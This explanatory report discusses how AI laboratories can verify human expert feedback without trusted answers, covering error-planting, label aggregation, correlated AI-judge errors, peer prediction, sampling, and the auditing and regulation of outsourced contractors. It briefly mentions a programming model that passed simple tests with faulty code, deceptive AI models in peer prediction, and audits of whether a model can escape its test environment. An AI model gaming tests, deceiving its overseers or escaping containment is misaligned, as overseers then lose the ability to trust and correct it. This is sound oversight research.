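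A laboratory can sometimes create a trusted answer by planting the mistake. It takes a sound reply, multiplies a dose by ten and sees whether the reviewer notices. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, a proposed system for testing AI in companies, define the reviewer's catch rate as the share of planted defects that the reviewer finds. The share of work that goes out with an error is then roughly

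errors that get through = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 10% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of them, 4% of all drafts go out with an error. Ali and colleagues suspect that the catch rate for fluent drafts with citations is below 70%, but they have not yet run the experiment.

Survey researchers use a similar trick. In the studies behind *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, a third of the brand names and scientific terms on the questionnaires did not exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was wrong. Invented items and planted errors avoid the problem of faulty answer keys, but they only test for mistakes that somebody thought of, which excludes outdated advice that the person planting the errors still believes.

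### Repeated labelling and the Dawid-Skene algorithm

If a laboratory has no trusted answers, it can have several contractors judge the same items and take the majority vote. This gives the best and worst contractors equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published an algorithm that uses only the votes to estimate each contractor's accuracy and the right answers together.

Suppose physicians A, B and C each judge whether 20 chatbot answers are safe. They all agree on 12. Of the other eight, A disagrees with the other two physicians on one, B on two and C on five. For simplicity, assume that safe and unsafe answers are equally common and that each physician is equally accurate on both.

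The algorithm can start by treating the majority as correct. A then has 19 of 20 right (95%), B has 18 (90%) and C has 15 (75%).

Next, it uses these accuracies to reconsider every item. On the item where A stands alone, either A is right and the others are wrong, or the reverse. The odds in A's favour are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 0.70

which is a 41% chance that A is right. This is the E-step, for "expectation".

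The M-step (for "maximisation") recalculates everyone's accuracy using these probabilities instead of the majority's verdicts. A now gets 0.41 of a point instead of zero for the lone dissent, and B and C get 0.59 each. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

| Stage | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | C's accuracy | Chance that A's lone dissent is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
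| Majority vote | 95% | 90% | 75% | 41% |
| After one update | 95% | 89% | 72% | 49% |
| After two updates | 96% | 88% | 71% | 53% |
| Final | 98% | 86% | 71% | 79% |

The algorithm overrules the majority on that item because A agrees with the others more often than they agree with each other. That could be very useful when one contractor is much better than the rest. But with only 20 items, one changed vote could alter the result, so a laboratory would want hundreds of items.

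The full version estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it can allow for a physician who often calls safe answers dangerous but rarely calls dangerous ones safe. It still sorts items into fixed classes, which suits "safe or unsafe" better than a score for helpfulness. *AGORA* (2026) shows mathematically that the model does not fit when quality is a matter of degree, and that it may then fail to beat a plain average of the scores.

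### When raters make the same mistakes

The more serious weakness is the assumption that, once the true answer is fixed, one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Take two raters who are each right on 85% of yes-or-no items. If they work independently, they agree 74.5% of the time:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

When they agree, they are right 97% of the time (0.7225 / 0.745), so their agreement is strong evidence.

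If both contractors instead paste every item into the same chatbot, which is also 85% accurate, they will agree on every item but still be right only 85% of the time. A vendor that judged contractors by their agreement would wrongly rate this pair as excellent.

Adding an honest third rater, also 85% accurate, does not help. The honest rater agrees with the copiers 74.5% of the time. Starting from the majority vote, the Dawid-Skene algorithm estimates the copiers' accuracy at 100% and the honest rater's at 74.5%. A tier based on those scores would promote the two copiers over the honest rater.

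Less extreme versions of this are common among AI models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that such a panel is worth, where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

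effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The Dawid-Skene algorithm scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% of a simple majority vote.

More accurate judges can share more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three frontier models from different companies on preference comparisons. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent votes. A panel of six frontier models was worth 1.9 independent votes. Adding five weaker models raised that to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the panel's majority vote from 90.0% to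 91.5%. The panel of three models from different companies was still more accurate, at 93.3%.

People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human raters on the same tasks would be equivalent to four to six independent votes. But those were ordinary annotators, and physicians with the same training could be equivalent to fewer. Under the formula, a panel of any size is limited to 1/ρ votes. If physicians' errors had a correlation of 0.25, a hundred physicians would count as fewer than four independent votes.

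Some algorithms allow for shared errors, including the one in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). They can help when some raters are closely tied and others are not. But if two raters always agree, their votes alone can't show whether they are two perfect experts or two users of one chatbot. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the shared mistakes, so the laboratory still needs gold items.

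### Paying for informative answers

Peer prediction is another way to give contractors a reason to work carefully, even when nobody can mark their answers. It pays people according to how well their answers predict those of others. One version adds a bonus when two raters give the same answer to the same item and subtracts a penalty when they give the same answer to two different items. The penalty is needed because raters paid only for agreement could all choose answer A every time. With the penalty, people who always choose A gain nothing, because the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

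Copying a chatbot defeats this version as well. If honest raters are again 85% accurate and A and B are equally often the better answer, honest raters agree on the same item 74.5% of the time and on different items 50% of the time, for an average score of 0.245. Two people who copy the same chatbot agree on the same item every time and score 0.50, about twice as much.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer also run a chatbot on the items. The penalty is then calculated only from pairs of items to which the buyer's chatbot gave the same answer. This cancels out agreement that can be explained by the chatbot's answers, leaving whatever people contribute beyond them. The table assumes that the buyer's chatbot is 85% accurate and gives exactly the answers that the cheats copied.

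| Pair of raters | Ordinary score | Score after allowing for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose A | 0 | 0 |
| Both judge independently | 0.245 | 0.125 |
| Both copy the chatbot | 0.50 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The new method ranked a real rater above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for ordinary peer prediction and 68% for the Dawid-Skene algorithm. In the worst tenth of trials, both older methods did worse than guessing.

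The cheats were simulated, and the method worked best when the buyer and the cheats used the same model, but a real contractor can choose among many models. Zhang and colleagues also warn that catching someone who mixes their own judgement with a chatbot's may require a substantial number of trusted answers. Scores for honest work would also shrink as chatbots improved, because experts would have less to add.

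The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, was designed for questions that have no answer key at all. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 20 physicians are asked for the right dose of a drug and for a prediction of how their colleagues will answer. Seven know that the guideline has changed and give the new dose, and the other 13 give the old one. The seven expect most colleagues to be out of date, and the 13 have never heard of the new dose, so the group's average prediction for it is 14%. Its actual share is 35%, so it scores log(0.35/0.14), or about 0.92. The old dose scores log(0.65/0.86), or about −0.28. The informed minority therefore earns more for its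 answer, whereas a majority vote would have counted that answer as wrong. Accurate predictions earn a separate reward.

The same principle can be used to choose an answer as well as to pay for one. MIT News reports that choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, on questions that included state capitals, art prices and dermatologists' diagnoses. This method can't help if none of the physicians has read the new guideline. It could also favour a confident minority who wrongly believe they know something their colleagues don't.

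All of these payment schemes depend on contractors answering separately. Members of a chat group could agree to choose A whenever the user's question starts with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. If the scheme paired them with each other, their answers would match on every item and vary between items, so they would earn as much as the copiers did under ordinary peer prediction. Running a chatbot would not expose them, because their rule is unrelated to its answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to AI models, proves that a lone deceiver loses out but leaves collusion as an open problem. Assigning items at random across a large workforce would at least make it rare for two members of the same group to be paired.

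### Independent judgement and targeted reconciliation

A simpler defence is to have experts judge separately first and discuss only the cases where they differ. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model for legal and other professional work, describes how Thomson Reuters recommends doing this. The project first recruits people from the exact subspecialty and looks for gaps in the draft instructions. The experts then independently judge a calibration batch that deliberately includes many borderline cases. They discuss their differences, and the project updates the instructions before the main round.

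In the main round, experts again work alone. They then discuss only the items they disagree on, and a neutral expert settles any deadlock so that the more stubborn person does not win by default. Chen and colleagues use the reconciled answers as the reference, rather than a majority vote. They recommend the process from experience and do not report how much it improved accuracy.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Two independent raters who are each 85% accurate disagree on 25.5% of items and make the same mistake on 2.25%. If discussing those disagreements leads to the right answer nine times out of ten, another 2.55% of items end up wrong, for a total error rate of 4.8% instead of 15%. If both raters copy the same chatbot, they never disagree, so discussion can't catch their errors and the error rate stays at 15%.

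*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) shows why the independent step matters. Three annotators wrote their own rubrics and scores for ten answers to business cases, then reviewed an AI's rubric and grades for the same answers. They called the AI's grading acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time, but their own scores were within ten percentage points of the AI's only 40% of the time, and within ten points of each other's 47% of the time. The sample is tiny, but an auditor who saw only the approval rate would have badly overestimated the agreement.

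Reconciled answers can also be used to check an AI grader. For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), people independently labelled 732 rubric items and resolved their differences, and an AI grader matched 96.9% of the final labels. The grader also gave the same verdict on 553 of 556 items in three separate runs, though that measures only its consistency.

### Sending experts the cases where models disagree

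Getting two expert opinions on every item is expensive. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used disagreement among six AI models to decide which cases experts should see. The task was to classify what a maths tutor was doing in each utterance, using 29 categories and a written guide to them. Two experts with doctorates in the learning sciences had spent six months improving the guide. He, Zhou and colleagues went back to the earliest version and tried to improve it in a few hours.

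The models labelled 6,595 utterances, and the researchers selected 120 contested ones. Each expert labelled 60 of these and explained each choice without seeing the models' labels. A model then used the explanations to rewrite the guide. In another version of the experiment, the experts reviewed and edited changes that a model had proposed.

| Guide that the models followed | Expert time for the revision | Models' accuracy on 4,032 test utterances |
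|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | None | 53.4% |
| AI's edits, checked by experts | 0.9 hours each | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts' own labels and reasons | 2.8 hours each | 64.9% |
| Experts' version after six months | Part of a project of about 300 hours each | 57.8% |

Checking the AI's edits gained almost nothing, while three hours of blind judgement beat the guide from the six-month project. The comparison favours the short method, because the same two experts had already learned the material over those six months. Their agreed labels were also the standard for the test. The result comes from one project, but it is a good reason to ask experts for their judgement before showing them a model's answer.

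Reviewing only the items on which models disagree misses the mistakes that all of them make. In Kohli's main test, about 90% of the panel's errors fell on items where at least one model disagreed. An expert who reviewed only those items would have read 68% of all items and still missed 29 errors. A laboratory should therefore also have experts review a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

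### Correcting an AI judge with a small expert sample

A random sample also makes it possible to correct a cheap judge's overall result. In prediction-powered inference, an AI grades everything, experts grade a random subset, and the difference between them on that subset becomes the correction:

estimate = AI's average on all items − average of (AI's grade − expert's grade) on the sample

Suppose an AI judge marks 80% of 10,000 answers as correct. Experts grade a random sample of 200 and find that the AI wrongly marked 20 as correct and four as incorrect. The AI therefore overstated the share of correct answers in the sample by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 72%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The experts' 200 grades alone would give a margin of about 6 points, and the laboratory would need roughly 345 expert grades to match the combined method.

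The correction removes the AI judge's bias however poor the judge is, but a poor judge saves little expert time. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that needs 400 expert grades without the AI judge would still need at least 200 with it.

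*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) applied the method to two sets of answers to 179 questions. The AI judge found that one set covered 10.0 percentage points more of the expected claims. Correcting this with expert grades on 22 randomly chosen questions raised the estimate to 15.5 points, but the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from −1.9 to 33.0. Pairs of experts agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.48. The formula treats the experts' grades as the truth, so it can't correct a mistake they share with the AI.

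A laboratory could use the same formula to check contractors by putting their grades in place of the AI's. Trusted experts would judge a random sample of a delivered batch again, without seeing the contractors' answers. The standard sample-size rule that Ali and colleagues use gives 196 judgements for a rate near 85% and a margin of 5 points. That is less than 2% of a batch of 10,000, and fewer than it takes to show that a single contractor errs less than 1% of the time. The laboratory would learn the quality of the batch but not which contractors to keep.

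### Tests, proofs and AI critics

A computer can check some kinds of work regardless of whether the worker has a doctorate, bought the account or used a chatbot. Software tests run a program and compare its output with the expected result. Formal proofs allow a stricter check because they break an argument into steps so small that a proof checker, such as Lean, can confirm that each one follows from the last by fixed rules.

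A proof can still check the wrong thing. Someone might prove that a dosing program never recommends more than the safe maximum, but a program that always recommends zero also satisfies that claim. Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases that someone included, which is why the programming model that Wen and colleagues trained could pass simple tests with faulty code.

Tests can also reject good work. *GRADUS* (2026) had people audit the automatic checks for AI agents in simulated airline and retail tasks. On the airline tasks, the auditors agreed 81% of the time on whether a check was correct and 78% on whether it was too strict. They found the checks mostly sound, but reaching that conclusion required human judgement.

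Many expert answers can be partly checked, but few can be checked completely. For the warfarin question, software could confirm that a cited trial exists, that a quotation appears in it and that the arithmetic behind a dose is right. A physician would still have to judge whether the advice suits the patient, but could spend all of the review time on that.

AI critics can help with the rest by pointing out possible mistakes for a reviewer to accept or dismiss. The PhD students in DeepFact became far more accurate once AI agents challenged earlier labels with evidence, but the experts who edited AI proposals for He and colleagues gained almost nothing. One likely reason is that the students had to weigh two opposing cases, while the other experts started from a finished text that was easy to accept.

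The benefit also depends on how many of the errors missed by the reviewer the critic catches. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors. If the critic catches 70% of the rest, together they catch 88%, but if it catches only a quarter of the rest, the total is 70%. A laboratory could measure this by planting errors and comparing the catch rates of reviewers with and without the critic.

### Ranking the methods when no trusted answer exists

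This ranking orders the methods by how much each can guarantee about correctness, though a method near the bottom can still be worth using. Gold items are not included because a laboratory needs a trusted answer to make them.

| Rank | Method | Guarantee without a trusted answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof | The stated claim follows from its assumptions | The claim may be the wrong one |
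| 2 | Automatic tests | The work passes every case tested | Untested cases |
| 3 | Planted errors | A limit on how often reviewers miss errors of the planted kinds | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |
| 4 | Random sample judged again by an independent panel | A range for what the panel would say about the whole batch | Mistakes the panel shares with the contractors |
| 5 | Independent judgement, then reconciliation | No figure, but someone examines every dispute | Mistakes that nobody disputes |
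| 6 | Peer prediction and the truth serum | No figure, but careful work pays best if others are honest | Collusion |
| 7 | Dawid-Skene algorithm | Accuracy estimates that hold only if mistakes are unrelated | Copying and shared training |
| 8 | AI critic | None by itself | Errors that the critic and reviewer both miss |

Methods 4 to 7 would all miss the outdated advice about one drug if every physician involved had learned it. Automatically comparing the advice with a drug database would catch the error within seconds, as long as someone had updated the entry.

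## Who can verify the overseers when they are outsourced and pseudonymous

Of the checks in the previous section, comparing advice with a drug database requires only the advice. To find out whether a whole tier of physicians makes the same mistake, a checker needs the delivered judgements, the instructions the physicians were given and a way to tell which judgements came from the same person. The contractor, the vendor and the laboratory each hold part of this information, and outsiders hold almost none.

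### What each party can see

Contractors see little beyond the task. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. They choose a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt and sometimes the whole conversation, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. These contractors evidently know whose model they are rating, unlike Katya, the Mercor contractor whose managers spoke only of "the client".

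The written summaries help anyone who checks the work later, because a summary that misses the point suggests the contractor skimmed the prompt. Letting contractors choose their tasks is less helpful. A contractor who always picks short, easy prompts can build an excellent record that is a poor guide to how they would handle a hard one.

OpenAI's contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which can include where the user lives. OpenAI filters the chats before contractors see them but acknowledges that some personal details get through. This makes outside verification harder, because re-grading the answers would expose private conversations to more strangers. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

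The vendor has the contractor's legal name, test results, payment records and any warnings, but it usually can't see how the feedback affected the model. The laboratory can see that effect, but it may receive each judgement with only an account number attached. It can then follow one account over time, but it can't tell whether the same physician also works for two other vendors under different numbers. If it bought an opinion on the same question from each vendor, it could count one person three times and take the agreement as strong evidence.

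The table gives a typical arrangement, though contracts differ.

| Party | Contractor's identity | Client | Individual judgements | Scores and removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Own | Sometimes | Own | Partly |
| Vendor | As far as its checks go | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Laboratory | Often only a number | Yes | Yes | What the vendor reports, plus its own checks |
| Public | No | Rarely | Only in released datasets | No |

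The public mostly gets a sentence or two about these overseers in a system card, a laboratory's document on a new model's training and safety tests. In its card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic wrote that it engages people through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that it expects these platforms to pay fairly and provide safe working conditions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) lists information from human trainers among the training data, and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) mentions human preference data.

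None of these passages gives the number of raters, their qualifications or how often they agreed. Anthropic's commitments cover how platforms treat workers, which matters for its own sake but is not evidence of accuracy. All three companies have since released newer models, whose cards may be more detailed.

### When finding faults costs the vendor money

Most of the records that could reveal bad work belong to the vendor, which loses money when it finds any. Suppose a vendor sells 50,000 comparisons at $10 each and pays its contractors $7 for each one, leaving it $150,000. If 10% of the comparisons are careless, checking all 50,000 at $2 apiece costs $100,000 and replacing the 5,000 bad ones costs another $35,000, which leaves the vendor with $15,000.

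A vendor that doesn't check keeps the whole $150,000 unless the laboratory notices. If getting caught would cost it one similar contract, checking pays only when

chance of getting caught × $150,000 > $135,000

which means a chance above 90%. If it would lose three such contracts, 30% is enough. These figures are invented, and a real vendor could check a sample instead of everything. It also sells to a small number of large customers who talk to each other, so its reputation may be worth far more than three contracts. But a vendor that expects the project to end soon has little financial reason to look hard.

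The laboratory can change this calculation cheaply. Suppose the contract allows at most 2% careless work, and the laboratory re-grades 100 random comparisons and rejects the batch if more than five are careless. If its graders can recognise careless work, the laboratory will catch a vendor with a 10% rate 94% of the time and wrongly reject one with a 2% rate less than 2% of the time. With a 94% chance of being caught, the vendor makes more money by checking its work, even if only one future contract is at stake.

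The laboratory's own staff may not want to check the batch for problems either. A team that has waited six weeks for it and already scheduled a training run has little incentive to find flaws that would mean discarding it. This is one reason to have someone outside both companies draw the sample.

### Scale AI's exposed files

Vendors also have to keep their records safe, and Scale AI did not. Unprotected project documents that came to light in June 2025 exposed information about thousands of contractors, according to TechRepublic. Spreadsheets listed personal Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". Two files were titled "Good and Bad Folks" and "move all cheating taskers", and others recorded pay disputes.

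The documents also exposed clients' secrets. Google's manuals described weaknesses in its chatbot, then called Bard, such as trouble with complex questions. Scale had tried to hide its clients' names, but some files still carried Google's branding. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech. Other documents described at least ten projects for Elon Musk's xAI, including "Project Xylophone", a set of 700 prompts meant to improve conversation on a wide range of subjects.

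Outsiders could edit some of the contractor files, which is the most worrying detail for the reliability of feedback. Someone could have changed "cheating" to "high quality", or the reverse, and any tier based on that label would have been wrong. Nobody has reported that this happened. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems.

The leak came weeks after Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, so a vendor with confidential instructions from Google and xAI was partly owned by one of their competitors. TechRepublic cites a Reuters report that Google and Microsoft were backing away from Scale, though neither had confirmed it. Any central register of contractors' identities would need an owner with no stake in a lab or vendor, and much better security than a shared document.

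### What outsiders could learn from HealthBench's numbers

Outsiders can check a lot about anonymous graders if each one has a stable ID. OpenAI released HealthBench's grades with an anonymous ID for each of 186 physicians, so Borgohain and Mariathas could check how strict each one was. Without the IDs, a few very harsh graders could have looked like general disagreement. If physicians had graded some cases twice, the IDs would also have let outsiders test each one's consistency.

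The IDs did not include a specialty, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess. A language model assigned each conversation to one of 26 specialties, and the researchers assumed that each physician's specialty was the one that physician had graded most often. They left out the case under study so that it could not influence the guess. On average, only about 42% of a physician's cases came from the guessed specialty. If OpenAI had given a cardiologist mostly general questions, the researchers would have counted that cardiologist as a family doctor.

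Wrong guesses shrink any real effect. Let a be the share of cases labelled "own specialty" that really are in the physician's specialty, and b the share of the remaining cases that are too. Then

measured difference = true difference × (a − b)

If a were 50%, b were 20%, and physicians disagreed 5 percentage points less often within their own specialty, the measured difference would be only 1.5 points, which the researchers could easily have missed. One extra column listing each physician's real specialty would have allowed a much better test of whether this credential matters, using grades OpenAI had already paid for.

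OpenAI may have had a good reason to leave it out. If it published each physician's country and specialty, colleagues might recognise some of them, because 60 countries and 26 specialties make 1,560 possible combinations and many of the 262 physicians would be the only one in theirs. Publishing the specialty alone would leave about ten physicians per group on average, although the smallest specialties might have only one or two. OpenAI could instead publish broader groups, or let an outside statistician analyse the full records and release only the results.

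### Pseudonyms or names

Contractors have good reasons to stay unnamed. Scale's spreadsheets linked people's email addresses to accusations of cheating, and Scale itself listed some bans as mistakes. A doctor who grades answers about abortion or vaccines could face harassment. A lawyer might have to mark down an answer that favours one of their firm's clients. Pseudonyms can also improve judgements, since a junior physician is freer to disagree with a famous one if neither knows who the other is.

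An auditor who has a doctor's name, rather than just an account number, can look up their licence, find out whether the maker of the drug in question pays them, or notice that they also work for a rival laboratory. A medical board can discipline a doctor for reckless advice only if it knows who they are. People may also take more care over work that carries their name.

That last effect evidently has limits. Humanity's Last Exam named its contributors, and many of its questions still had faults, even allowing for how the contest selected them.

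The case for publishing overseers' names seems weak. A buyer needs to know that each account belongs to one real person with the licence they claim, and how often that person is wrong. None of this requires a public name, but someone other than the vendor should be able to find the name after a fraud or a serious mistake.

### Checking people without naming them

An independent registry could hold contractors' names and give each person a number that stays the same at every vendor. Mercor already pays an outside company, Persona, to check identities, but a registry would have to answer to laboratories and contractors as well as vendors. It would also have to keep names private except under conditions agreed in advance, such as proven fraud.

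The registry could create the number by combining a passport number with a secret key and running both through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The same passport always produces the same number, so a laboratory would notice if three vendors had sold it opinions from the same physician. The key is necessary because there are few enough passport numbers that someone could otherwise try them all. A person with two nationalities could still get two numbers unless the registry also compared names, birth dates or faces.

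If bans followed a contractor's permanent number, someone whom one vendor banned by mistake could lose access to the whole industry. At present, that person can go to another vendor. Bans would need an expiry date and a right of appeal to someone outside the vendor. The registry could also give each laboratory a different set of numbers, so that two laboratories could not combine their records on the same person.

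A vendor can verify a doctor's licence without learning the doctor's name. A medical board would give each doctor a digitally signed statement of their name, specialty and licence status. Through a technique called selective disclosure, the doctor could then prove to a vendor that the board signed the words "licensed cardiologist" without showing the rest. The vendor would check the signature with the board's public key and recheck the licence status periodically, since a board can withdraw a licence. Many boards would first have to set up such a system.

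Neither method proves who is at the keyboard. A real doctor could pass both checks and then hand the account to someone else, as some Outlier account owners apparently do. Face checks at random moments during work would make this harder, but they would also give honest contractors less privacy.

Re-grading a random sample works even if the identity checks fail, because it tests the work. The vendor has to deliver the complete batch before the auditor draws the sample; otherwise, the vendor could polish the selected items. The auditor should then recruit graders through a different channel, hide the original judgements from them and report the error rate directly to the laboratory. Re-grading the previous section's sample of 196 judgements would take about 16 hours at five minutes each. At $200 an hour, that comes to around $3,300, less than 1% of a $500,000 contract. If each judgement takes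 an hour, the cost rises to about $39,000, or 8%.

### How clinical trials and financial audits handle it

Drug companies have outsourced expert work for decades. They often pay a contract research organisation to run a trial, but under the international guideline on good clinical practice, the drug company remains responsible for the quality of the data. The company's records identify patients by code number. The hospital keeps the list linking those numbers to names, and monitors and government inspectors can visit to compare the reported results with the original medical records.

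Doctors who run a clinical trial have to give their names and disclose financial interests, and the US Food and Drug Administration can disqualify those who submit false data. For difficult judgements, such as whether a patient had a heart attack, many trials use a separate committee that does not know which treatment the patient received. An AI laboratory could copy much of this. Ordinary contractors would still be identified by number, but the senior reviewers who approve a batch would give their names, and an inspector would have the right to see the list that matches contractors' numbers to their names.

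When a company outsources work such as payroll, its financial auditors can rely on a report by a second auditor who has tested the payroll firm's controls over several months. They also write directly to banks to confirm balances, because a client could forge a statement. The equivalent for expert feedback would be to ask the medical board about a doctor's licence instead of accepting the vendor's word that it had checked.

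Auditors have a conflict of interest, since the company they audit pays them. After the energy company Enron collapsed, a US law reduced this conflict but did not remove it. The law barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect audit firms.

The accounting profession is now moving into AI. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of an audit firm, mentions a new service that combines SOC 2, a standard examination of a service company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Such an examination might well have caught Scale's open documents, but it would not measure how often Scale's physicians were wrong.

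Expert feedback is harder to audit well than work in medicine or accounting. In those fields, an inspector can compare a report with an original record, such as a blood test result or a bank balance. No such record exists for a judgement about which of two answers has the better tone, so an auditor can only confirm that the contractor followed the process and see whether a second panel agrees.

### What European rules require

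The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document how they made them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form for this. In one field, companies describe how they obtained and selected their data, including the "methods and resources used to annotate data", which should cover experts' comparisons and rubrics. The recommended length for this field is 300 words, which also have to cover synthetic data and, in some cases, rights to third-party data.

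A company has to show this field only on request to the EU's AI Office or national authorities, who must keep it confidential. A business that builds medical software on the model has no right to see it under the Code, although it can see a general description of how the company cleaned and processed the data. Companies must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years, which would help a regulator investigate a failure later. But the form has no field for error rates, agreement between raters or raters' qualifications, so a company could truthfully answer "Licensed physicians, recruited through vendors" without disclosing how reliable their feedback is.

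Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta has said it will not sign. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* welcomes the field on annotation but warns that open text boxes invite sparse answers. The institute wants companies to publish their documentation, name the organisations that annotate their data and describe the human work involved. Naming these organisations would at least let outsiders connect a report of cheating at one of them with the models it might have affected.

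Companies must also publish a separate summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this requirement to every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it covers expert feedback used in training. Feedback bought from a vendor probably counts as a private dataset from a third party. Companies have to list such datasets only if they are publicly known or the company wants to make them known. Otherwise they can describe them in general terms, and they don't have to give the exact mix of sources. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it applies only to breaches of the disclosure rules, so a company would not be fined under them for poor data that it summarized accurately.

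It isn't obvious where expert feedback belongs in the summary. A guide on the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), puts reinforcement learning from human feedback under synthetic data, next to data that other AI models generate. This makes some sense, because a model usually writes the answers that people compare, but few readers would look under "synthetic" for a rubric that a physician spent hours writing.

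*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five of these summaries published by January 12, 2026, and none from a major provider. The number should grow, because the AI Office was not due to start enforcing the rule until August 2, 2026, and companies have until August 2027 for older models. Blankvoort and colleagues also developed 242 measures of a summary's quality, which assess whether the document is clear, complete and easy to use, but not whether the data it describes is good.

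### Whether the new US auditors will check human feedback

Six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) promised something closer to an outside check when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should have internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

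In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by December 31 "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The published commitments do not mention raters, vendors or human feedback. The controls cover models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems. An auditor could reasonably argue that alignment includes the judgements used to train a model. If contractors approve confident answers they had no time to check, a control that monitors the finished model may find the problem late or not at all.

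Nothing obliges the auditor to take that view. Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules, but the complaint is correct. An auditor could agree to test only whether a model can escape its test environment, report that the controls work, and never ask which vendor supplied the feedback.

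The companies also agreed to announce a roadmap for their technical controls by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Any company could include in these measures the re-grading of a random sample of the feedback it buys, and the roadmaps will be the first chance to see whether one does.
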